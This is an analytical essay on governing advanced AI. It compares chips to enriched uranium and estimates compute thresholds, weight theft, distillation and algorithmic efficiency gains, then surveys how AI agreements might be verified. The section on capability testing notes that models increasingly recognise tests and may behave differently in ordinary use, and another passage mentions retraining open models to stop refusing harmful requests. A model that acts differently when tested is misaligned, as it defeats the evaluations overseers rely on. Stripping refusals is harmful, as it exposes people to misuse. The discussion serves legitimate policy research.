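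Those thresholds are high because the harm in the example is only five times the cost of controls. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, and controls still worked 90% of the time, the threshold would fall from 67% to about 5%. A government that fears a catastrophe can therefore tolerate very little spread.

With a 5% chance of spread, waiting costs on average less than half as much as controlling now, but it raises the chance of harm from 3% to about 4.4%. A government that cares more about avoiding the disaster than about saving money could reasonably decide not to wait.

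### What the model leaves out

Waiting may not produce an answer. Suppose the government then imposes controls anyway, unless the capability has already spread. With a 5% chance of spread, the expected loss is slightly higher than from controlling at the start (23.4 against 23), so a 3% chance of an answer is enough to make waiting worthwhile. With a 50% chance of spread, the expected loss from an unsuccessful wait is 26.5, and waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 50%.

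The government may not know the probabilities either. According to the OECD chapter, people have very little idea how likely the different outcomes of climate change are, for example. Waiting can still help if the government learns the probabilities in the meantime. But while they are unknown, a precise threshold such as 58% is useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter.

The model does not account for rivals reacting to one another's choices. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a review of work on competing companies, explains that possible competitors reduce the value of waiting and encourage earlier investment. The same pressure can push governments to acquire a dangerous capability before their rivals do. Early controls might calm such a race if both sides accept them, but they might make it worse if a government expects a ban and hurries to acquire the capability before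 the ban begins.

Controls also take away benefits, such as electricity or new medicines, and the loss from controls should include them. If including them raised that loss from 20 to 30, controlling now would lead to a total loss of 33, more than never controlling at all, while waiting with a 5% chance of spread would lead to a loss of about 13. People who expect different amounts of benefit from a technology can therefore disagree about early controls even when they fully agree about the danger.

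Finally, once a capability is legal, companies invest in it, customers rely on it and officials build careers on it, so later controls cost more and governments enforce them less well. Controls can also be hard to remove. The economist Charles Sims counts political inflexibility among the things that make environmental policies hard to reverse, and therefore a reason to delay or weaken them. A government might sensibly hesitate to adopt a rule that its successors could never repeal, even if the rule looks right today.

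### The conditions for a sound deferral

The theory and the model imply four conditions for deferral to be worthwhile. The conditions partly compensate for one another, so a deferral that easily meets three can still be worthwhile if it falls somewhat short on the fourth.

**The wait must yield information that bears on the dispute.** The Saudi study is weak in this respect because it focuses on commercial feasibility. A simple test is to ask each side beforehand which finding would change its mind. If neither can name one, the deferral has no option value, though it may still allow a useful agreement on other matters.

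**The spread must be slow or visible.** The chance of spread grows with the length of the wait. At 5% a year, it reaches the 67% threshold in about 21 years, but at 20% a year it does so in about five. Waiting may therefore pay for a two-year study of a technology but not for a ten-year study of the same technology. If the spread is visible, a government that sees the first signs can end the wait early. The timely-warning condition from nuclear safeguards also applies, with the time the capability takes to spread in place of breakout time.

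**Later controls must still work.** In the example with a 5% chance of spread, waiting remains the better choice even if controls cost more than three times as much after the wait, or if their chance of working falls from 90% to 45%. If both happen, waiting is no longer the better choice. Controls can also fail because nobody can check compliance any more, as happened with multiple warheads once missile testing had ended. Before putting off a decision, the parties should ask what they would need to enforce the strictest likely outcome, and whether they will still have it.

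**The default must be tolerable**, because governments often never return to a deferred question. In the example, if the default is that nobody controls the capability, waiting is better than controlling now as long as the chance that nobody returns to the question is below about 65%. If the harm doubles to 200, that threshold drops to about 25%.

The parties can also choose a different default, in which the government bans the capability during the wait and lifts the ban if the capability proves harmless. If this temporary ban costs 4, a fifth of the full cost of controls, the whole plan costs 11.8 on average. That is slightly more than waiting without a ban when the chance of spread is 5%, but the temporary ban becomes the cheaper plan once that chance exceeds about 13%. Permanent controls from the start cost much more, at 23.

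The calculation works only if the government can lift the ban. Pindyck also considered a policy that society could partly reverse, recovering some of its cost. The more of that cost society can recover, the less reason it has to wait before acting. An expiry date would make the ban easier to lift, though it would also give the ban's opponents a reason to stall.

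## Does AI have anything like enriched uranium?

Governments can safely put off decisions about enrichment partly because a bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Restricting chips gives governments considerable control over who can build the most advanced models, but much less over existing models, because a finished model is a file and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

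### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives an early, detailed comparison of the nuclear and AI production chains. In the nuclear chain, mills and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material. In the AI chain, factories make chips, and developers use them to turn data into a model that may be harmless or dangerous. Both chains are slow and expensive, which gives outsiders time to notice them.

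The match between chips and uranium is loose, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips do the processing, so they resemble centrifuges more than uranium, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. On that reading, the finished model corresponds to enriched uranium. This weakens the analogy a good deal, because in AI only the hardware is easy to count. Nuclear inspectors monitor both the centrifuges and the uranium, and can still look for the uranium if they lose track of the centrifuges.

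The same paper rates the ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on four properties that make something easier to control:

| | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can its owner keep others from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
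| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgments, but the reasons behind them are sound. Two developers cannot use the same chip at the same moment, but any number can use the same algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Skilled people are hard to compare, and their civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control them.

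*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology and collects the usual objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because researchers also learn something when they discover that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

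### How many chips does a large model take?

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of uranium-235 as 25 kilograms. A rough equivalent for chips would be the number a developer needs to train an advanced model. Sastry and colleagues mention a regulatory threshold of 10^26 total operations in a training run.

Suppose a developer uses the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, so finishing in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips. Based on the power figures that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 servers, these chips would draw about 40 megawatts before counting networking and cooling, which is too much for an ordinary office.

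But 32,000 chips are a tiny part of the world's supply. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 20 million, so one large training run needs less than 0.2% of it.

Large enrichment and fuel plants pose the same difficulty for inspectors because a small error in the accounts can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. Chips have one advantage over uranium here, because they are separate objects that an owner can count exactly, though outsiders can't yet count them nearly as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company reports, analysts and the press, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. These estimates are good enough to compare the United States with China, but an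 outsider using them wouldn't notice if 32,000 chips went missing.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. If all of them were H100s, they would be enough for three such training runs at once.

### A short list of suppliers

The strongest argument for comparing chips to enriched uranium is that their supply is concentrated. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues, whereas some steps in making an advanced chip have only one.

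Nvidia still dominates the design of AI chips, but less than it did. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics chips above 90%, but Google now has chips of its own design with the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips that are made in large numbers.

Factories make the most advanced chips by printing extremely fine patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this. It planned to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36% more than the year before, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing*. A government that wanted to track every new machine would therefore have relatively few to follow.

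Most of the leading chip designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. It had 73% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. That figure covers chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. Its nearest rivals, Samsung of South Korea and SMIC of China, had 5.9% and 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running without delays. Three companies share that market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

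Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power rented abroad, so it understates what these companies can use.

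China is working to replace foreign suppliers. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the market for DRAM, ordinary computer memory, from 4% to 10% in a year, although Counterpoint Research does not list it among the makers of high-bandwidth memory. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that American export controls would encourage a supply chain without American parts. Using a chokepoint can therefore weaken it, because each refused sale gives the buyer another reason to build its own factory.

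A stockpile of AI chips also loses its usefulness much faster than one of highly enriched uranium, which helps whoever controls the supply. The uranium lasts practically forever, so a state that has enough for a bomb never needs to buy more. AI chips last several years, and the total stock grows so fast that the last two years of sales make up most of it. A country that lost access to new chips would keep its old ones but soon fall behind.

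### What chips do not reveal

Uranium is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can sample. Chips emit no comparable signal, so customs officers cannot find them with a radiation detector. An inspector who does find a chip cannot tell by looking at it what it was used to compute.

Data centres are easier to find, since they need large buildings, cooling and a lot of power. The world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. An owner might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground.

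Most of what AI chips do is also harmless. Enriched uranium has few civilian uses beyond reactors, and a government can track every kilogram of it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Banks, hospitals, film studios and universities use AI chips directly. A system strict enough to examine everything done on the chips would intrude on a large part of the economy and give whoever ran it great power over everyone else. This is a serious drawback of chip controls even if they work perfectly, and a good reason to limit the controls to very large clusters.

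The most important difference is that somebody who gets a finished model can skip training, the step that controls on chips restrict best. Running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, by the 2024 paper's estimate. That is about a thousandth of the number used for the training run in the example above.

### Stolen and published weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and a hacker or an employee could send it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in a little over two hours. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft, whereas a plant that lost 25 kilograms of enriched uranium would eventually find a gap in its accounts.

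Secrets about nuclear weapons have also leaked. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite its intense security. But anyone with a stolen bomb design still needed a rare material, enriched uranium or plutonium, to build the bomb. Someone with moderate technical skill needs only enough chips to run stolen model weights.

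Good security can reduce theft of a model's weights, but it makes no difference when the developer publishes them. An open-weight model is available to people no chip supplier would knowingly have helped, and users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Sastry and colleagues found no obvious parallel in nuclear history. The nearest would be a government giving away unlimited enriched uranium.

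How much this matters depends on how far the published models are behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber security tasks. These lags are short enough to worry anyone who hopes that chips will hold back a dangerous capability for years.

Open models may also be further behind than they look, because a developer can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, and a model that matches a rival there may still do worse on long or unusual work. An average lag also hides variation between capabilities, and a government afraid of one capability needs to know the lag for that one. The institute's range is therefore probably the better guide to cyber risks, but it doesn't show how long a government would have in biology.

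### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own, weaker model on the replies. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights. If the replies include worked steps, the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well this can work in January 2025. It trained six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 reasoning model. In its test on a model with 32 billion weights, training on R1's answers worked better than the kind of training used for R1 itself.

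A rough calculation shows why chip controls do little to restrict this. Developers usually estimate that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a fragment of a word, in the training text. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with the 32-billion-weight model would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. This excludes the computing power used to create R1 and the original small model, which somebody else had already paid for.

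Distillation is much better for catching up than for taking the lead. DeepSeek had full access to its own model, but a rival distilling another company's model would have to query it through accounts that the owner can close. Some developers show only a summary of their models' reasoning, which gives an imitator less to learn from. The copy also tends to be weakest on questions that the imitator didn't ask the original.

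### Training across many sites

Developers usually put their chips close together because the chips must constantly exchange results during training, and distance slows the exchange. If developers could spread training over many small sites, inspectors would have no single large building to look for.

This is already possible for smaller models. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines across three continents, using about a trillion tokens of text. By the same rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/1,700 of 10^26. Larger runs will probably follow. Large companies can already link several of their own data centres over fast private connections.

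Spreading the chips out makes a run harder to detect, but the run still needs at least as many chips, and usually more, because some of them spend time waiting for data. Controls on chip sales would still affect a scattered run, but a rule that relied on spotting large data centres might miss it. If several firms in different countries each did part of the work, officials would also have to decide whose run it was.

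### The shrinking threshold

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computing power. This weakens any fixed computing threshold, even if nobody steals, publishes or distils anything.

If the computing power behind a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only 1/*f*^*t* of the original amount. The time for a tenfold fall is therefore:

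*t = ln 10 / ln f*

Estimates of *f* vary by author, with the yearly gain put at about threefold, about sixfold, or between 16-fold and 60-fold. The table applies these figures to the 32,000-chip run, assuming the same kind of chip and the same 90 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Chips needed after two years | Time until eight chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3,600 | 7.5 years |
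| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 890 | 4.6 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 125 | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 9 | 2.0 years |

Eight chips fit in one server. The last column is not a forecast, since it assumes that the gains continue at the same rate for years, and some of them may stop or work only for large models. Better chips would speed up the fall. If each year's new chip did 40% more work than the last year's, a threefold yearly gain in algorithms would become a 4.2-fold gain overall, and the number of chips needed would fall tenfold in 1.6 years instead of 2.1.

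Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. A researcher who looks only at improvements in training methods will tend to get a lower number. One who compares the first model to reach a certain score with later models that reach it more cheaply will also count gains from better data and distillation. The broader measure is more relevant for a government worried about spread, because it does not matter which shortcut a newcomer took.

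*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an early interview by Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, treated control through chips as temporary. Its introduction suggested that within a decade or two, a home computer might be able to train models that then required a supercomputer. This is in line with the threefold estimate, but the period would be much shorter if the higher estimates are right.

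A regulator can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing it at least once a year. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, a threshold that was right at the start would be three times too high by the end. If they improved 60-fold, a yearly review would be close to useless. Each reduction also brings in more developers. In the interview, Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. Officials can get to know 30 organisations, but not all the developers that an eight-chip threshold would cover. The IAEA has never had this problem, because engineering advances have not reduced the significant quantity of uranium tenfold every couple of years.

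### Why the leaders still need so many chips

Better algorithms also help the leading developers, who can get more from each chip and use their large clusters to build systems that nobody could build before. The newest capabilities have therefore continued to appear first at the developers with the most computing power, even as older capabilities got cheaper.

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year for everyone, and the leaders also quadruple the number of operations they use each year, which matches the six-month doubling Heim described in the interview. Together, these gains advance the leaders by a factor of 12 a year. A developer that starts level with them but is stuck with its original chips advances only threefold. After two years it is about 13 months behind, and the gap keeps growing. It can still reach any fixed level of ability eventually. If that level is enough to cause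 mass harm, the developer's lag behind the leaders does little to protect others.

This argument is weaker if much of the gain comes from distillation, since the leading developer has no better model to distill. Followers would then improve faster per chip than the leader.

The short lag of open models suggests that something like this is happening. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need 2.1 years to catch up through a threefold yearly gain alone. Catching up in four months would take a thousandfold yearly gain, which nobody claims. So either the best open developers have much more computing power for training than China's 5% share of chips suggests, or they learn a great deal from the leaders' models and publications, or the tests overstate how good their models are. All three are plausible. Chip owners use much of their computing power to serve customers rather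 than to train models, so ownership is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

### Two tests from arms control

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI the work of the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Their work suggests asking whether outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. If outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, they need inspections to verify an agreement to limit the technology, but when the technology is widespread, inspections also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

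Missiles in fixed silos do fairly well on both counts, since they are recognizable as weapons and separate from ordinary industry. Uranium enrichment does badly on the first, but nuclear plants are few and isolated, so a government can let inspectors in without revealing much about the rest of its army or economy. Biology does badly on both, because the same tanks can serve civilian or military purposes and, as Daley points out, the building around them may be full of commercial secrets.

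AI models look more like biology than like uranium. The same model can help a programmer repair software or help an attacker break into it, and the two uses may differ only in the request. Companies and armed forces are adopting such models in much of their work.

Large training clusters are somewhat easier. Daley places them between missiles and biology, because they are big physical installations but may serve research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the military at once. A rule about the size of a training run partly avoids the first problem, since inspectors would only have to establish how many operations the chips had performed, not whether the purpose was military. The second problem remains, because records of those operations could also reveal how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Whether inspectors can count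 the operations without learning these things depends on the state of chip monitoring.

Daley argues that training runs are worth watching in the near term but warns that they are not a permanent measure of capability. Reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computing power when they answer. This weakens a rule about training, but chips are no less important, because the extra computing also requires them.

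### What chips control, and for how long

Access to chips largely determines who can train a model more capable than any that exists, and probably will for as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models and a few companies supply most of the hardware. Chips limit access to any single capability for a much shorter time. On current estimates, an open model may come close to matching it after four to seven months, and the computing power needed to build it from scratch may fall tenfold in seven months to about two years.

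Chips also limit how widely a model can be used after training. Most AI computing power already goes into running models rather than training them, according to Sastry and colleagues. A government that wanted millions of copies working day and night on cyber attacks would need data centres full of chips, even if it had stolen the model. This limit should last longer than the limit on training, although more efficient models will loosen it as well.

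Controlling chips provides almost no protection against a small group that needs one copy of an existing open model. It is also a poor way to control specialised models, which can perform impressively in a narrow field with far less computing power than a general model needs. If such a model were dangerous, a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss it from the start.

Applied to AI, the timely-warning condition from nuclear safeguards requires officials to recognise a dangerous capability in a closed model and respond before an open model matches it. If recognition took two months and the response took three more, officials would finish a month too late if the open model lagged by four months, but two months early if it lagged by seven.

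## Which commitments on AI could be verified?

Governments could start checking some commitments on AI almost at once, mainly those about large data centres that a country has declared. With several years of development, they could probably also check what the chips in those data centres are doing. Nobody knows how to confirm that a country has no small hidden cluster of chips, that no spare copy of a model exists, or that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

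*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, separates the task of confirming that a country has described its declared work accurately from that of confirming that it is not doing other work in secret. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks.

### Counting chips

A country could promise to declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could begin this immediately, because it requires access rather than new technology.

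*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable now. This April 2026 review sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: usable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research and development, and speculative. The ratings come from one academic's reading of the published literature rather than a panel of experts, so they are a rough guide.

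Visits take a lot of labour, so researchers have proposed that chips confirm their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated in 2024 that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari considers the software version feasible in the near term. The method depends on keeping the key secret, so a version that could withstand a hostile government with the chip in its own laboratory needs more research.

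New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. A registry could assign each chip an ID at the factory and record every later owner, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material from plant to plant. Ansari also considers a registry a near-term measure.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could name the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, roughly 30 times as many as a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them.

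### Looking for undeclared data centres

Analysts can look for undeclared data centres in satellite images and electricity records. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites this large if nobody is trying to hide them. One classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

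Smaller data centres look more like other commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts.

Whether inspectors could enforce a limit on training runs depends heavily on where governments set it. Published proposals for an international limit range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 90-day run on H100s would take about 320,000 chips at the higher limit and about 320 at the lower. Outsiders would have a good chance of spotting 320,000 undeclared chips in one place, but almost no chance of spotting 320. As algorithms improve, governments will probably have to lower the limit, which would make undeclared runs harder to find.

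The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it holds only if nobody is hiding anything. If a government tried to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They examined eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that these paid less attention to hidden sites than to monitoring known ones.

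### Adding up a data centre's work

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the most it could have computed. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors verify as much of this as they can. They then check whether the unverified chip-hours would have been enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

A site with 10,000 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors verified 95% of its work, the other 5% would be about 6 × 10^24 operations, too few for a forbidden run of 10^25. At a site ten times as large, the unverified 5% would be enough for six such runs, and inspectors would have to verify more than 99% of the work to rule out one.

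Inspectors could verify declared training by re-running samples of it. In a method called proof-of-learning, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit adapted for regulators in 2023, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training. Inspectors later repeat short stretches to check that one saved version leads to the next. Suppose 1% of the declared stretches are false, and repeating a false stretch always exposes it. If inspectors repeat 300 stretches chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false stretch (1 − 0.99^300). They can check a very long run this way while repeating only a small part of it.

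This is harder in practice. A computation may not give exactly the same numbers the second time, so inspectors have to distinguish small differences from false records. According to Ansari, nobody has yet proved that the existing methods are secure or made them practical for the largest training runs. Inspectors would also have to load the developer's code, data and weights onto another computer, in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

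A cryptographic proof could avoid the need to share this material, because it lets one party show that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured how much for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, all of which are far easier than training a leading model. It also lists seven unsolved problems.

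*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records fingerprints of a model's intermediate results and later re-runs only the parts that a customer selects, inside a protected area of a processor. It is for companies that pay others to fine-tune and run models. It is easier for a customer to check a supplier than for a government to check a rival, but commercial demand could pay for some of the development.

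### What is a chip doing?

Inspectors could also infer what chips are doing from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They did so in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested them against owners who want to mislead inspectors.

Even a classifier that is 95% accurate produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of each kind would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. Those flags would help inspectors decide where to look, but they would be poor grounds for an accusation.

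Researchers are now taking measurements closer to the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, ordinary use of AI models and unrelated work. Some recordings included undeclared training mixed into declared use, the case that matters for a treaty. This is still laboratory work on one type of chip, and a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips.

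Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Operators could still use the chips to answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model across groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Ansari rates external limits of this kind as near-term but warns that new training methods need much less communication, so the limits may gradually become less effective.

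Equipment built into the chips could monitor them most closely. James Petrie, a researcher on chip security, has proposed spreading 10,000 small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would let its part of the chip work only while the owner held a valid licence, and together the circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari suspects that they would have to be larger to resist tampering. In another design, FlexHEG, a separate processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and records the chip's work. As of April 2026, nobody had built either design and tested it against physical attack.

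Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had started in April 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs until some time between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little room for delay. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of FlexHEG. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Using existing chips would avoid much of the four-year wait, but both estimates are guesses about equipment that nobody has built.

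Governments that cannot wait have the cruder option of agreeing to switch off some of their declared chips. Inspectors can confirm this from the power supply without learning anything about the models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback when other monitoring leaves doubts. It would allow a verifiable freeze at known sites, but it would also stop all the harmless work on those chips.

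### What can a model do?

A government may care more about what a model can do than about how a developer trained it. To rely on another country's test results, it needs to know that the developer tested the right model, that the testing did not expose either side's secrets, and that the tests work.

Scher and Thiergart propose running the tests in the protected area of a chip, which would run only software that both sides had approved. The testers could confirm, without seeing the model's weights, that it was the one customers use. Some AI chips already have such an area. But Ansari reports that existing versions do not work across many chips at once, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

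The tests themselves are a bigger problem. If a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it has the ability. They learn much less if it fails, because better instructions or further training might still bring out the ability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

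Governments could verify a promise to run a particular test and report the score, but not a promise that the model is harmless. Scher suggests using tests to warn of possible violations. If models kept improving under an agreement meant to hold them back, inspectors would have reason to look for forbidden work.

### Who has a copy?

A promise not to publish a model's weights is fairly easy to check, because other people would find the published copy. If the weights appeared anonymously, though, investigators might not be able to show who released them.

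It is harder to check that model weights stay in one place. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep them inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. A slow outgoing connection would give the owner more time to notice if someone were copying the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days.

Once a copy of a model's weights has left a monitored data centre, no known inspection can show how many other copies exist. A government could therefore put off a decision about publishing the model while the weights remained in the data centre, but once a copy had left, it could not verify a promise to delete every copy.

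### What are researchers working on?

Limits on chips would not stop researchers from improving algorithms, so some people want to restrict certain kinds of research too. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft an agreement of this kind, catalogued 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions.

Several verification methods are ready now, including whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees. Whistleblower programmes have a precedent in American financial regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

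Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person on a secret project independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project with 100 people and 18% for one with ten. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because a government would pick loyal staff and frighten the rest. Baker and colleagues therefore describe whistleblower programmes as ready to use but of uncertain effectiveness.

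At organisations that declare their work, inspectors could use automated tools to review code and flag forbidden research without showing the code to a person. The inspectors would have to confirm that the tools had checked all the code and that nobody had fooled the tools. Full-time auditors are a simpler alternative, similar to the inspectors American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

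Much AI research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the models' innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. If inspectors reviewed all training on large declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, a secret group would find it hard to use its discoveries there. Only a small number of people, probably tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. That small number would matter less if AI systems took over most of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might report it.

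Scher warns that governments could also use surveillance of researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A promise about research is therefore a poor first commitment, even though some of the methods for verifying it are ready.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Most of these checks could expose information unrelated to the agreement, such as a company's trade secrets or a government's military software. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

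In one model, a state could arm in secret while another state monitors it. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets two conditions. It must reveal enough that the first state would not gain by cheating, but so little that the monitoring state would not gain more by exploiting the information, for example in an attack, than by keeping the agreement.

Leaving out the lower value that states place on future gains, the first condition is:

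*[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the cheating state would lose if the agreement ended, *G* is its gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, the monitoring must have at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. As AI gets cheaper to develop, a secret effort becomes more likely to succeed, and governments will need stricter monitoring that exposes more of their secrets.

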